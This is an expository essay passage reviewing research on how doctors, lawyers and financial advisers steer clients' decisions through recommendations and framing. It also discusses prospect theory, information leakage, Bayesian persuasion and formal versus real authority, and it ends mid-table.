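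Outside the laboratory, disclosure may have little effect, good or bad. *Patient Responses to Physician Disclosures of Industry Conflicts of Interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised trial with about 1,900 patients, some of whom received a letter before their appointment about payments their doctor had accepted from companies. The letter made patients better informed about the payments but did not detectably change their trust in the doctor or whether they kept the appointment. Most of them presumably had a medical problem and no easy way to find another specialist. Even a client who fully understands her adviser's conflict of interest can do little about it unless she can get advice from someone without one.

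## Recordings of real consultations and audit visits

Real patients and clients can ask questions, go home to think or consult a knowledgeable relative, which few people in the experiments could do. *What would you recommend doctor?* describes consultations in which 25 women with early breast cancer heard about two treatments with equal survival. Each took home a short decision aid, and a specialist nurse visited her about a week later. A wording that influences answers on a questionnaire may no longer have an effect after that week. Patients can also respond in ways that a questionnaire doesn't allow. In eight of the 25 cases, the patient or her partner tried to hand the decision to the clinician, and one woman did so five times over two consultations.

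Recordings of real consultations provide weaker evidence about causes than experiments do. If most patients whose doctors recommend surgery go on to have it, the advice may have persuaded them, or doctor and patient may both have reacted to the same scan. Random assignment would separate these explanations, but Pieterse and colleagues point out that manipulating what doctors say to real patients is difficult and can be unethical. They used filmed consultations instead.

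### Prostate cancer patients and their urologists

Men with early prostate cancer can choose active treatment, meaning surgery or radiation, which may leave them impotent or incontinent. They can also choose active surveillance, in which doctors leave the cancer untreated and test regularly for signs of growth. *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions* (Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2017) followed 257 men through this choice. Scherr's dissertation, *Empowering Patients as Decision Makers in the Context of Early Stage Prostate Cancer* (2017), reprints the study and gives the details.

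The men were patients at four American veterans' hospitals. Each man received a decision aid around the time of his biopsy and, before learning the result, said which treatments he thought he might have if it showed cancer. The researchers then recorded the appointment at which a urologist gave him the diagnosis and discussed treatment. They later checked the men's medical records and could establish what treatment 211 of them had received.

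| Urologist's recommendation | Men | Received active treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Active treatment | 118 | 97 (82%) |
| Neutral | 56 | 14 (25%) |
| Surveillance | 37 | 2 (5%) |

The men's earlier preferences had no detectable relationship with the care they received. Only 32 of the 211 men had preferred surveillance, so the margin of error on that comparison is about 20 percentage points either way. The study may therefore have missed a moderate effect of preferences, but it could not have missed one close to the 77-point gap between men advised to have active treatment and men advised against it.

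Besides the urologist's support, surveillance had the advantage of being roughly what happens if a man does nothing. This may partly explain why nearly all the men advised to choose it did so, while 21 of the 118 advised to have active treatment apparently did not have it. Some of those 21 may have had surgery at another hospital without the researchers knowing.

Urologists' advice varied with the patient's age and his Gleason score, a grade based on how abnormal the biopsy tissue looks. All the men had scores of 6 (lower risk) or 7 (intermediate risk). Among men with a score of 7, urologists recommended active treatment to almost all the younger men and about half of the older ones, and were mostly neutral with the rest. Among men with a score of 6, they recommended it to about three quarters of the youngest and far fewer of the older ones. Urologists recommended surveillance to only two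 of the 41 men who had initially preferred it.

The urologists discussed the patient's sexual function in 67% of appointments but asked how important sex was to him in only 12%, so they had little basis for tailoring their advice to his preferences. Patients or their companions asked for a recommendation in about a fifth of appointments, so the urologists must have volunteered most of their recommendations.

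### Whether the advice or the tumour decided

Scherr tested whether the medical facts explained both the advice and the choice. A man of 55 who learns that his tumour is the more dangerous kind, for example, may want it out whatever the urologist recommends. Scherr first predicted each man's treatment from his age, Gleason score, hospital and decision aid. Adding his initial preference, interest in sex and anxiety about cancer did not improve the prediction, but adding the urologist's recommendation improved it a great deal. Men of similar age with the same Gleason score tended to receive different treatments when their urologists gave different advice.

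That weakens the rival explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a urologist knows more about a tumour than its score. One urologist advised an older man with a low-risk cancer to have treatment because an unusually large share of his biopsy samples contained cancer, and the man might have chosen treatment after hearing that from anyone. Scherr suggests that more clinical data would only strengthen her main conclusion. This is right for the claim that medical facts outweighed patients' preferences, but the more those facts explain patients' choices, the less of the effect can be attributed to the urologists' advice.

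Differences between doctors are better evidence that advice itself influences patients' choices. Scherr cites research by Hoffman and colleagues showing that the use of surveillance varied widely depending on which physician a man saw. If men see whichever urologist is available, differences in their tumours are unlikely to explain this variation, although the sickest men may go to particular specialists. Scherr recorded only about five consultations per urologist, too few to show much about such differences.

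The measure of preference also has a weakness, because the men answered a vignette before they knew whether they had cancer, and a man may sensibly change his mind once he has a diagnosis. This objection applies less to anxiety about cancer, which the researchers measured again about a week after the diagnosis, with much the same results.

Some men overruled their doctors. One younger man with an intermediate-risk cancer chose surveillance against his urologist's advice because he could not afford to miss work. But only 11 of the 211 men received a treatment that was unusual for their age and tumour, and preferences explained most of those cases.

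*Concordance between influential adverse treatment outcomes and localized prostate cancer treatment decisions* reports a somewhat more encouraging result, with 61% of 224 men receiving a treatment that fitted the side effects they said had influenced them. But there were only two broad kinds of treatment, so a fair number would have matched by chance. Most of the men wanted to share the final decision with their doctor, about a third wanted to make it themselves, and only six wanted the doctor to make it.

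Following the urologist's advice may still have served many of Scherr's patients well. American cancer guidelines in 2012 did not list surveillance as an option for men with a Gleason score of 7 who could expect to live more than ten years. One large trial later found that surgery reduced deaths compared with watchful waiting, which is less intensive than surveillance. Another found no survival benefit. When the evidence is that unsettled, a man can reasonably prefer to give up some chance of a longer life to avoid impotence, and his urologist needs to know about that preference before giving advice.

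### What counted as steering

Scherr's team recorded which treatment urologists recommended, and Dutch researchers have coded the less obvious ways in which doctors favour an option. In *Use of implicit persuasion in decision making about adjuvant cancer treatment* (2016), Engelhardt, Pieterse and colleagues analysed recordings of 105 consultations about further treatment after breast cancer surgery. The options were chemotherapy, hormone-blocking drugs taken for at least five years, both, or neither. Such treatment lowers the risk that the cancer returns by about 1 to 15 percentage points, but many women get only the side effects.

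Two researchers coded each transcript for behaviour that could suggest a right answer without openly recommending it. They found between two and ten kinds of this behaviour in every consultation, with a median of five. The table shows the main kinds, as described by Engelhardt, Pieterse and Stiggelbout in *Implicit persuasion in medical decision-making*.

| What the oncologist did | Share of consultations |
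|---|---|
| Mentioned fewer than five side effects | About 80% |
| Presented treatment as what "we" or the profession favour | About 80% |
| Gave information on side effects after the decision | About two thirds |
| Stressed benefits or played down side effects | About half |
| Stressed that side effects could be controlled | About half |
| Let the patient decide something secondary, such as when to stop | About half |
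| Presented the advice as coming from a guideline | About a third |
| Treated hormone therapy as part of a package with chemotherapy | About a third |
| Presented the proposed course as the mild version | About a fifth |
| Commented on the patient's character, such as her optimism | About a tenth |

Several of these practices are stronger versions of the framing tested in the experiments. Researchers studying order effects moved the risks from the top of a brochure to the bottom, but these oncologists often left them until after the patient had agreed. An oncologist can also propose four courses of chemotherapy instead of the usual six without saying anything false, but the patient may then compare four courses with six and never consider having no chemotherapy.

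The coding was broad, so it does not show that oncologists manipulated all 105 women. Engelhardt and colleagues admit that the threshold of five side effects is arbitrary. Oncologists commonly left the details to a specialist nurse, although the patient usually saw the nurse after deciding. An oncologist who said "We are in favour of" a treatment may have been telling the truth, since a team of specialists discusses each case beforehand. Oncologists who played down a side effect were often trying to comfort a patient who had just said she was afraid of it.

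Oncologists steered 96% of patients towards hormone therapy, regardless of the expected benefit, and about half of those with the earliest cancers towards chemotherapy. They generally described hormone therapy as harmless, in one case as just "a little tablet every day". But when they seemed to favour chemotherapy, they sometimes pointed out that hormone therapy was not as harmless as people think. The same oncologist might say both to different patients, depending on which treatment the oncologist preferred, with no apparent medical reason for the difference.

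Engelhardt and colleagues also found that patients were less likely to postpone the decision when the oncologist used more of these behaviours. Steering may have hurried them, or oncologists may have spoken more one-sidedly to women who already seemed ready to agree. The two explanations can't be separated using the recordings.

Training doctors to share decisions does not reliably stop this. In *An absence of equipoise*, a study of consultations about breast cancer surgery, surgeons who had received training and a conversation aid for eliciting patients' preferences still made firm pronouncements about treatment in 36% of visits. A surgeon in the untrained group had not yet discussed the choice of operation with the patient when he told a nurse, within the patient's hearing, which one they were going to do.

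Clinicians using a Dutch decision aid about check-ups after breast cancer were more careful. *Evaluation of the Implementation of the Dutch Breast Cancer Surveillance Decision Aid* found that nearly all stressed that the woman's preferences would guide the decision. But some also told her what they or the guideline would normally advise, and said she was free to choose something else. A woman could reasonably find this advice useful, though it also makes any other choice an exception she might feel she has to justify.

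### Divorce lawyers and clients who resisted

Researchers have recorded far fewer meetings between lawyers and clients. In the best-known study, Sarat and Felstiner observed and taped about 115 meetings in California and Massachusetts. *Law and Strategy in the Divorce Lawyer's Office* examines one of them closely. The client was furious about a court order that barred her from a house she still owned jointly with her husband. She had moved out as a gesture of goodwill, and his lawyer had then obtained the order without the court hearing her side.

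Two of the main subjects in such meetings were what the legal system and its people are like, and whether to negotiate or go to trial. The first strongly affects the second. A client has usually never met the judge, so most of what she knows about a trial comes from her lawyer's description of him. If the lawyer describes him as unpredictable, settling looks better, even though the wording of the offer hasn't changed. The settlement experiments left this out because they told participants their chance of winning. In a real case, that figure also comes from the lawyer, if the client gets one at all, and she can rarely check it.

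Divorce clients nevertheless resisted their lawyers' definition of the problem. In *Law and Social Relations*, Sarat and Felstiner describe meetings in which lawyers and clients had different agendas. Clients wanted to talk about why the marriage had failed, which mattered little to the legal task of ending it. A client who keeps returning to her husband's behaviour is refusing to let the lawyer define the problem, even if she doesn't object to any of the lawyer's advice. *Enactments of Power* (Felstiner and Sarat, 1992) accordingly treats power as something lawyer and client negotiate as they talk, rather than something the lawyer simply has.

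A divorce client may be better able than a cancer patient to resist a professional's framing, because she knows more than her lawyer about her husband, children and house, and usually has weeks to return to a subject. But *Putting the client to work*, a more recent study of French family law, describes relationships that range from exploiting the client to empowering her, depending on the class, race, gender and age of both lawyer and client and on the market for lawyers. These studies are close readings of conversations, so they can show how clients resist but not how often resistance changes the outcome.

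### The same case taken to different professionals

When two patients receive different advice, the doctor may have adapted it to them. Audit visits rule out this explanation by presenting the same patient or client to each professional. *Decision Making about Localized Esophageal Cancer Treatment* describes a similar method, in which clinicians each saw a simulated patient with esophageal cancer. Some offered a choice and involved the patient in it, others only recommended a treatment, and some did both. They also differed widely in which options, benefits and harms they mentioned, so the options a patient can choose from may depend on which clinician she sees. An analysis of real consultations about radiotherapy before rectal cancer surgery found similar variation in the benefits and harms discussed.

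*There is nothing to worry about* (Wegwarth and Gigerenzer, 2011) examined what German gynaecologists told women about mammography. According to *If doctors don't understand health statistics, how can they possibly properly counsel patients?*, the researchers booked telephone counselling appointments and asked explicitly about the benefits and harms. Wegwarth and colleagues later wrote that no gynaecologist gave all the information needed for an informed choice, and most gave no numbers.

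The few doctors who gave numbers mostly used "mismatched framing", stating the benefits as relative risks and the harms as absolute risks. Over ten years, screening prevents about 1 death from breast cancer per 1,000 women, a relative reduction of 20%. Suppose a harm affects 5 women in 1,000, or 0.5%. A doctor who quotes 20% and 0.5% makes the benefit sound forty times larger than the harm, although the harm affects five times as many women.

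The gynaecologists were a convenience sample, so the study can't show what proportion of the profession counsels women this way. Doctors outside Germany also leave out harms. Wegwarth and colleagues cite a survey of 317 Americans aged 50 to 69, of whom 91% said their doctors had not told them that screening can lead to unnecessary diagnosis and treatment, though some may have forgotten being told.

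For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained visitors to meet financial advisers in person and present prepared portfolios. One portfolio was weighted towards investments that had recently done well, another held a lot of shares in the visitor's own employer, and a third consisted of diversified index funds with low fees. A good adviser would discourage the first two and leave the third mostly alone.

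The advisers often encouraged visitors to chase returns, which can be profitable for an adviser because it gives him a reason to sell new funds. They also recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to visitors whose portfolios were already cheap and well diversified. Cheap index funds earn an adviser little. The advisers tended to correct a client's mistake only when doing so did not conflict with their own interests.

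Because the researchers chose the portfolios, the audit is good evidence of how advisers respond to different clients. Many advisers may sincerely believe that active funds do better, so it doesn't prove that they were cynical. If they do believe this, disclosing a commission, which had mixed results in the laboratory, would not improve their advice. The audit also doesn't measure how many real clients would have followed the advice, because the visitors were only pretending to want it.

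### Comparing the recordings with the experiments

Both recordings and experiments show that a professional's recommendation influences people's choices, even when it conflicts with what they first said they wanted. They also show that a professional can influence people without seeming to. The doctor's praise in the filmed consultations did not make viewers expect noticeably less say in the decision, and the patients in Engelhardt and colleagues' study may not have noticed that the oncologist was asking them how to have chemotherapy instead of whether to have it.

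The sizes of the effects are not comparable. The praise in the film experiment moved viewers' preferences only slightly, whereas the choices of Scherr's patients differed by 77 percentage points depending on the advice they received. Real advice may be more powerful because it comes from someone who has seen the biopsy and may perform the operation. But the 77 points also include the tumour's own influence on the men's choices, which the film experiment removed by design.

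It would be equally unsafe to estimate the total effect of steering by multiplying each behaviour's effect in the experiments by how often oncologists do it and adding up the results. Most consultations contained several kinds of steering, and one kind may change the effect of another. A patient who has already heard that "we" favour chemotherapy may be no more inclined to accept it after hearing that the nausea is manageable. Alternatively, the two remarks together may persuade her when neither would have alone.

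The best-known framing effect may not arise often in real consultations, because a doctor can choose between "90 of 100 survive" and "10 of 100 die" only if he gives a figure. Most of the gynaecologists in the observed consultations gave none. They told patients that screening was worthwhile, or that there was nothing to worry about.

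## Theories of why presentation changes choices

Psychologists have mostly tried to explain why people respond differently to the same facts, such as "90 of 100 survive" and "10 of 100 die". Their theories can explain only part of an adviser's influence, since some advisers give no figures at all. Economists have found that an adviser would still have quite a lot of influence over a client who always responded to the same facts in the same way.

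### Prospect theory and the disease problem

The usual explanation of framing effects is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they have now or what they expected. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) summarises how the theory values gambles. The value of a simple gamble is the value of its outcome multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome's probability. The curve relating outcomes to their value flattens as gains or losses grow, and it is steeper for losses than for gains.

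In a widely used version of prospect theory, a gain of x has a value of x to the power 0.88, and a loss of x has a value of −2.25 times that amount. Tversky and Kahneman estimated these figures in 1992 from choices about money. Winning $100 therefore has a value of 57.5 and losing $100 has a value of −129.5, so a person who follows the formula would refuse a coin toss to win or lose $100. Winning $200 has a value of 105.9, less than twice the value of winning $100.

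Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, from 1981, concerns an unusual disease that is expected to kill 600 people and two programmes for fighting it. Some people read that the first programme will save 200 people, while the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read that 400 people will die under the first programme, while the second has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. Either programme saves 200 people on average. People tend to choose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, and the gamble when they read about deaths.

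The value curve alone produces this pattern. The table uses the stated probabilities in place of the theory's weights, and leaves out the 2.25.

| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| People saved (higher is better) | 105.9 | 92.8 |
| People who die (lower is better) | 194.9 | 185.7 |

When the outcomes are described as lives saved, the gamble scores a third of 600 to the power 0.88. Saving 200 people for certain scores higher, because saving 600 scores less than three times as much as saving 200. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the gamble scores two thirds of 600 to the power 0.88. This is a smaller loss than 400 certain deaths, because the last 200 deaths add less than the earlier ones. Multiplying both losses by 2.25 to reflect people's greater sensitivity to losses gives 438.5 for the certain deaths and 417.7 for the gamble, so the gamble is still preferred.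 The reversal here therefore comes from the bend in the curve, although popular accounts often attribute it to the greater sensitivity to losses.

The calculation assumes that the wording changes the reader's reference point. Someone who reads about people "saved" must compare each programme with 600 deaths, while someone who reads about people who "die" must compare it with none. This assumption is plausible for the disease problem, but prospect theory has no general rule for which reference point a sentence will suggest, so it is easier to use the theory to explain a result than to predict one.

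The probability weights matter more when one outcome is unlikely, because people give small probabilities too much weight. In Guthrie's weak lawsuit, most of the students playing the plaintiff turned down $50 for a 1% chance of $5,000. On the value curve, the $50 scores 31.3 and the trial 18.0, so the curve alone predicts that they would settle. The trial scores higher only if they treated the 1% chance as more than about 1.7%.

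### Why death wording put people off surgery

The lung cancer experiment seems to contradict this. Describing outcomes as deaths makes people gamble in the disease problem, but it made McNeil and colleagues' participants avoid surgery, the treatment that might kill them immediately.

Radiation therapy causes no deaths during treatment, whereas neither programme in the disease problem is certain to prevent every death. Surgery's 10 deaths therefore come at the start of the loss curve, where it is steepest, and score 7.6 against 0 for radiation, again before multiplying by 2.25. Under survival wording, the same difference is between 90 and 100 survivors. The gain curve has flattened by that point, so the 10 missing survivors lower the score by only 5.1.

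The five-year figures also favour surgery more under survival wording. Surgery has 34 survivors and radiation 22, an advantage worth 7.1. When the same outcomes are described as 66 deaths against 78, the advantage is worth 6.3. If people weighed only the first and last dates, surgery's later advantage would exceed its early disadvantage under survival wording (7.1 against 5.1) but not under death wording (6.3 against 7.6). However, they also saw one-year figures, which favour radiation, and the theory has no rule for combining the three dates. So it predicts which way the wording should shift choices, but not how many people should choose surgery.

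The same curve also fits the opposite result in the Norwegian trial of blood pressure tablets, which supports the theory. The curve gives a value of 7.5 to a fall from 70 cases of disease to 56, and 5.4 to a rise from 930 healthy men to 944.

But these calculations treat percentages as amounts, such as numbers of lives. A patient faces a 10% chance of her own death, and prospect theory applies probability weights to chances. People give high probabilities too little weight, so a drop from certain survival to 90% should also feel large, and it is no longer clear which wording makes surgery look worse. The theory also assumes that people understood the figures, but many of Macchi and Zulato's students misread the cumulative deaths.

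### Descriptions that leave something out

The two versions of the disease problem are not fully equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and "400 people will die" leaves out the other 200, while the gamble's outcomes are stated in full. Some researchers think that people read the first phrase as "at least 200" and the second as "at least 400", which would give them a good reason to choose differently. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) doubt this explanation in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, because the same pattern appears with gambles for money, where people are unlikely to assume "at least".

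Prospect theory has trouble explaining why leaving out part of an option's description affects choices. The theory assigns no value to an outcome of zero, so it should make no difference whether the description of a gamble mentions the chance that nobody is saved. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024), 906 people online and 521 students chose between options that mentioned only the good side of an outcome, only the bad side, or both. The 18 resulting combinations can be paired to give 81 versions of the framing effect. The usual effect grew, disappeared or reversed depending on the pairing.

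DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults who resembled the population on most measures but were better educated. Each participant made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Every choice was between a certain outcome and an all-or-nothing gamble with the same average outcome. The table shows how often participants gambled, with examples that use the 600 lives of the original problem.

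| What the descriptions included | Gambled, gain wording | Gambled, loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Standard problem: half of the certain outcome, all of the gamble | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Both options in full | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Standard certain option; gamble without its zero outcome | 36.7% | 29.6% |
| Standard certain option; only the gamble's zero outcome ("2/3 chance that no people are saved") | 11.3% | 82.3% |
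| Certain option as a negation ("400 people are not saved"); gamble without its zero outcome | 62.0% | 20.7% |

Loss wording raised the share who gambled by 71 percentage points in the fourth row and lowered it by 41 in the last. A stable attitude to gains and losses could not produce swings like these. They are better evidence that selective emphasis changes choices than that equivalent descriptions do, because a reader who sees only "a 2/3 chance that no people are saved" doesn't know what happens the rest of the time.

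The second row is the fairest test of equivalent descriptions, and its result is the most surprising because most earlier studies had found no framing effect when both options appeared in full. DeKay and Dou found one, but with only 97 participants in that comparison. DeKay had 477 participants and found a gap of 10 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap appeared whichever option came first and was statistically significant in three of the four scenarios. He points out that the earlier studies were small and mostly took place outside the United States, so they may have missed an effect of this size.

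Several theories can account for the large swings in choices. In the explicated valence account, a description scores +1 if it mentions only the good side of an option, −1 if it mentions only the bad side and 0 if it mentions both. People prefer the option with the higher score. In the standard problem, the gamble scores 0. "200 people will be saved" scores +1, so people prefer it to the gamble, while "400 people will die" scores −1, so they prefer the gamble. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts a similar pattern, but holds that people reduce the numbers to a gist, and that "some people will be saved" sounds better than "some or none will be saved".

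Neither theory, in its existing form, predicts any effect when both descriptions are complete. DeKay therefore revised the scoring. He assumed that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", and estimated scores of −0.23 and −1 for the two phrases. The revised scoring predicts that complete descriptions will produce an effect about 39% as large as the standard one, and the observed effect was 42% as large. Since he estimated the scores from the same answers, the close match is only weak evidence for the revision. The revised scoring also worked on the two earlier samples with the same estimates, which is stronger evidence.

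When an adviser completes a description, the framing effect should shrink but may not disappear. DeKay's complete descriptions each used a single vocabulary, either "saved" and "not saved" or "die" and "do not die". NICE's advice to state both successes and failures mixes the two, so his result doesn't show that the advice fails. Real decisions also differ in structure from the disease problem. Garge and DeKay (2024) remark in *Framing Effects in Choices With Somewhat Risky Options* that sure things and all-or-none risks seem rare in real life. A patient choosing between two operations, for example, may have no certain option.

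### What a speaker's wording reveals

Under prospect theory, a framing effect is a failure of consistency. On another view, people who react to the wording are drawing a sensible conclusion about the speaker. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that two logically equivalent descriptions are not "information equivalent" if a listener can learn something relevant to her choice from which one the speaker uses.

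A four-ounce measuring cup with two ounces of water in it is both half full and half empty, but McKenzie and colleagues explain that speakers are more likely to call it half empty if it used to be full. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore guess that someone has poured water out. Similarly, a doctor who mentions an 85% survival rate may have chosen those words because the usual treatment does worse.

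Wording can also reveal what the speaker thinks. In a 1989 experiment by Duchon and colleagues, people gave a research team a larger budget when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie reversed this experiment by describing either an excellent team or a poor one and asking people to report its record to a manager. People were more likely to mention successes when the team was excellent, so participants in the earlier experiment would have been right to take "30 successes" as a good sign.

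How much a patient should infer from the wording depends on how speakers choose it. Suppose surgeons use survival wording for 80 of every 100 operations they favour and 40 of every 100 they oppose. A patient who thinks her surgeon is equally likely to favour or oppose the operation, and then hears "90 of 100 survive", should raise the probability that he favours it to 67%, so the wording works as a weak recommendation. She could infer nothing about her surgeon's opinion if every surgeon used survival wording for every operation, if the hospital had printed the sentence on a leaflet, or if an experimenter had chosen it at random. A surgeon who knows how patients react could also use survival wording whenever he wants their agreement, so the inference is safest when speakers choose their words without much thought.

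The leakage account justifies a listener's habit of drawing information from how a speaker frames options better than it justifies her answer in an experiment. The habit works in conversation, and she applies it to the questionnaire too. Similarly, a volunteer who follows a fictional doctor's bad advice may be right to trust her own doctor. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, also regards framing effects as evidence that people's ways of judging are adaptive, and not merely as evidence of irrationality.

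Rival explanations do not assume that listeners infer anything from the speaker's choice of words. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the common one, that beef labelled "75% lean" appeals more than beef labelled "25% fat" because "lean" has more pleasant associations. Leong and colleagues (2017) describe another, query theory, which holds that the word "lean" leads people to look for favourable evidence first and so to find more of it. A researcher could separate leakage from both by telling people that a coin toss had decided the wording. The effect should then vanish if it came from an inference about the speaker, and persist if either rival explanation is correct.

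The leakage account also applies to fewer cases than prospect theory does. It fits single descriptions, such as one survival rate, better than it fits the disease problem, in which both programmes are described in the same terms. A speaker who chooses to describe them by deaths may be showing pessimism, but it is hard to see why that should favour the gamble. McKenzie and colleagues, two of whom developed the leakage account, accept that nobody has established its relevance to such problems.

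For those problems they offer a different defence, which is that many people have no complete ranking of the options. A woman may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact figure. If she takes the hat over $15 on Monday and $15 over the hat on Tuesday, neither choice goes against her values. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra dollar would make her take the money, but she might still be unsure. A patient choosing between keeping her breast and a slightly lower chance of recurrence could easily be in this position. The surgeon's wording may then tip her choice without leading her to an option she ranks lower.

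Kahneman and Tversky maintained that people who show framing effects wish they didn't, which is true of many people but far from all. McKenzie and colleagues tested the claim in experiments they have not yet published in full. In one, participants considered a doctor who could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. Just over half thought it was in the patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's choice of words, and reading arguments on either side made no significant difference. Frisch had earlier run two experiments using the disease problem. Among people who answered its two versions inconsistently, 69% in one experiment and 47% in the other agreed afterwards that they should have treated both versions alike.

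### Steering a client who makes no mistakes

An adviser can also influence a client who is unaffected by wording, by controlling what the client finds out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) presents the standard model, using the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The model also applies to a surgeon who wants a patient to accept an operation.

A patient thinks there is a 30% chance that surgery is better for her and will accept it only if that chance rises to at least 50%, so without further information she refuses. Suppose the surgeon can choose which test to run but must report the result honestly. A perfect test would find that surgery is better for 30 in every 100 patients like her, and those 30 would accept. The surgeon can get more patients to accept by choosing a less accurate test, one that is always favourable when surgery is better and is also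 favourable in 3/7 of the other cases.

| Of 100 patients | Favourable report | Unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery is better (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Surgery is not better (70) | 30 | 40 |

A favourable report is right for 30 of the 60 patients who receive one, so each of them is exactly 50% sure and accepts. The surgeon has doubled the number of operations without lying, and every patient knows how the test works and what the surgeon wants. He cannot increase the number further, because if the test were favourable in 4/7 of the other cases, a favourable report would be right for only 30 of 70 patients, or 43%, and all of them would refuse.

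The surgeon's test contains real information, but he has designed it so that he gets all the benefit and the patients get none. If all 100 patients had refused without a test, 70 would have made the right choice. With the surgeon's test, 30 rightly accept and 40 rightly refuse, so the total is still 70. With the perfect test, all 100 would have chosen correctly.

A more demanding patient is harder to steer. In this example, the highest possible acceptance rate is the patient's starting belief divided by the belief at which she accepts, which is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. If she insisted on being 75% sure, the surgeon could win acceptance at most 40% of the time. The surgeon has no reason to inform a patient who already leans towards surgery, because she will accept without a test and a test could only lead her to refuse.

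Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that an adviser loses nothing by giving his report as a recommendation that the client always follows. So a researcher who observed only that patients followed the surgeon's advice could not tell whether the patients were gullible or the surgeon had chosen his test well.

The model makes strong assumptions. Both sides start with the same beliefs, and the patient knows exactly how the surgeon produces his reports, reasons perfectly about them and has no other source of information. The surgeon must commit to a test before seeing the result, and cannot misreport it. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this commitment is realistic where the law requires disclosure, as it does for American prosecutors with evidence that favours the accused, or where researchers must register a drug trial before enrolling anyone. It is less realistic for a private conversation. However,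 they show that the adviser may be free to hide results without changing the outcome, as long as the client can verify anything he tells her, and that he could not gain more under any other rules of communication. This limit applies only to clients who reason perfectly, so a surgeon whose patients also respond to wording might exceed it.

The surgeon in this example wants every patient to have the operation, whether or not it is better for her. If he wanted surgery only for the patients who would benefit, he would choose the perfect test. Between these extremes, Kamenica and Gentzkow find that bringing the two sides' interests closer can even reduce how much information the adviser provides.

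### Formal authority without real authority

The persuasion model leaves open how much a client should find out for herself. Aghion and Tirole (1997) take up that question in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. In their model, a principal holds formal authority (the right to decide), and an agent who works for her may gain real authority (effective control). Their examples include directors and managers, but the roles also suit a client and her adviser.

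There are at least three possible projects, which look identical until someone investigates. At least one would be very bad for the client, so she would rather do nothing than pick at random. She can make an effort to learn exactly what each project would bring, and she succeeds with probability E. The adviser succeeds with probability e. If she succeeds, she chooses the project she likes best, whatever he recommends. If only he succeeds, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it.

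The adviser therefore decides in effect with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose the client becomes informed 20% of the time and the adviser 90% of the time. Although the client keeps the right to decide in every case, the adviser in effect decides in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases and the client in 20%. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

Whether this is bad for her depends on how well their interests agree. Aghion and Tirole measure agreement as the share of her best possible benefit that the client can expect from the adviser's favourite project. If that share is 90%, she receives on average about 85% of her best possible benefit (0.2 + 0.72 × 0.9), before subtracting anything for her own effort. If it is 30%, she receives about 42%. Even then, she does better by approving his proposals than by acting only when she is informed herself, which would give her 20%. It is therefore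 reasonable for her to approve his proposals when she is uninformed, and learning that his interests differ from hers would give her no reason to stop.

Trust also affects how much a client learns. When the adviser is informed 90% of the time, becoming slightly better informed benefits her nearly four times as much if they agree 30% of the time as it does if they agree 90% of the time. A client with a trustworthy adviser is therefore right to do less research, and will have less real authority as a result. If she does more, he has less reason to investigate, because she will overrule him more often. Aghion and Tirole add that urgency and overwork shift real authority towards the adviser, because they leave the other person less time to find out. This applies to a patient who must decide this afternoon much as it does to an overworked executive.

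The adviser may even prefer that she stay uninformed. If he tells her something that makes it easier for her to investigate, she will more often choose her own favourite project, and he will less often get his. In the model, he gains from telling her only if the benefit he expects from her favourite, as a share of the benefit he would get from his own, is greater than e, his chance of being informed. A better-informed adviser is therefore less willing to help her check his advice. If e is 90%, for example, he gains from helping only if he expects her favourite to give him more than 90% of the benefit he would get from his own.

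The model fits organisations better than consultations in some respects. In its basic version, the adviser receives a fixed wage and doesn't respond to money, which rules out commissions. People in the model learn either everything or nothing, though most patients end up somewhere in between. An informed adviser also knows how much each option is worth to the client, whereas the urologists in Scherr's recordings seldom asked how much sex mattered to their patients.

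Aghion and Tirole note that approving everything is the client's best policy only if the adviser's favourite project would leave her no worse off than doing nothing. If one of the serious candidates would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until the adviser shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. For example, an investor could insist on seeing a fund's charges before she signs. This works only if the adviser can give her evidence she can check, not just his assurance that the fund is sound.

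## Whether the client's authority is hollow

An investor who won't sign until she has seen a fund's charges is using her right to decide. A sceptic could reply that even her reaction to the charges depends on how the adviser describes them, so the right is hollow. The sceptic's argument runs as follows:

1. What the client chooses depends on the presentation.
2. The professional selects the presentation.
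3. No presentation is neutral.
4. So the professional decides.

The argument needs the claim about neutrality, because without it the professional could decline to influence the client. But even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a choice can depend on several things. A patient's decision about surgery may depend on both the surgeon's wording and how much the patient minds being breathless.

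### How many choices depend on the wording

In the 1982 lung cancer experiment, 75% of people chose surgery under survival wording and 58% under death wording. Each person read only one version, so nobody knows what any of them would have chosen under the other. But if the two groups were alike, the people who would choose surgery only under survival wording must outnumber those who would choose it only under death wording by 17 in every 100. The table shows the smallest and largest numbers of people whose choice could depend on the wording, given these results.

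| Of 100 people, those who would choose | Fewest dependent on wording | Most dependent on wording |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery under both wordings | 58 | 33 |
| Radiation under both wordings | 25 | 0 |
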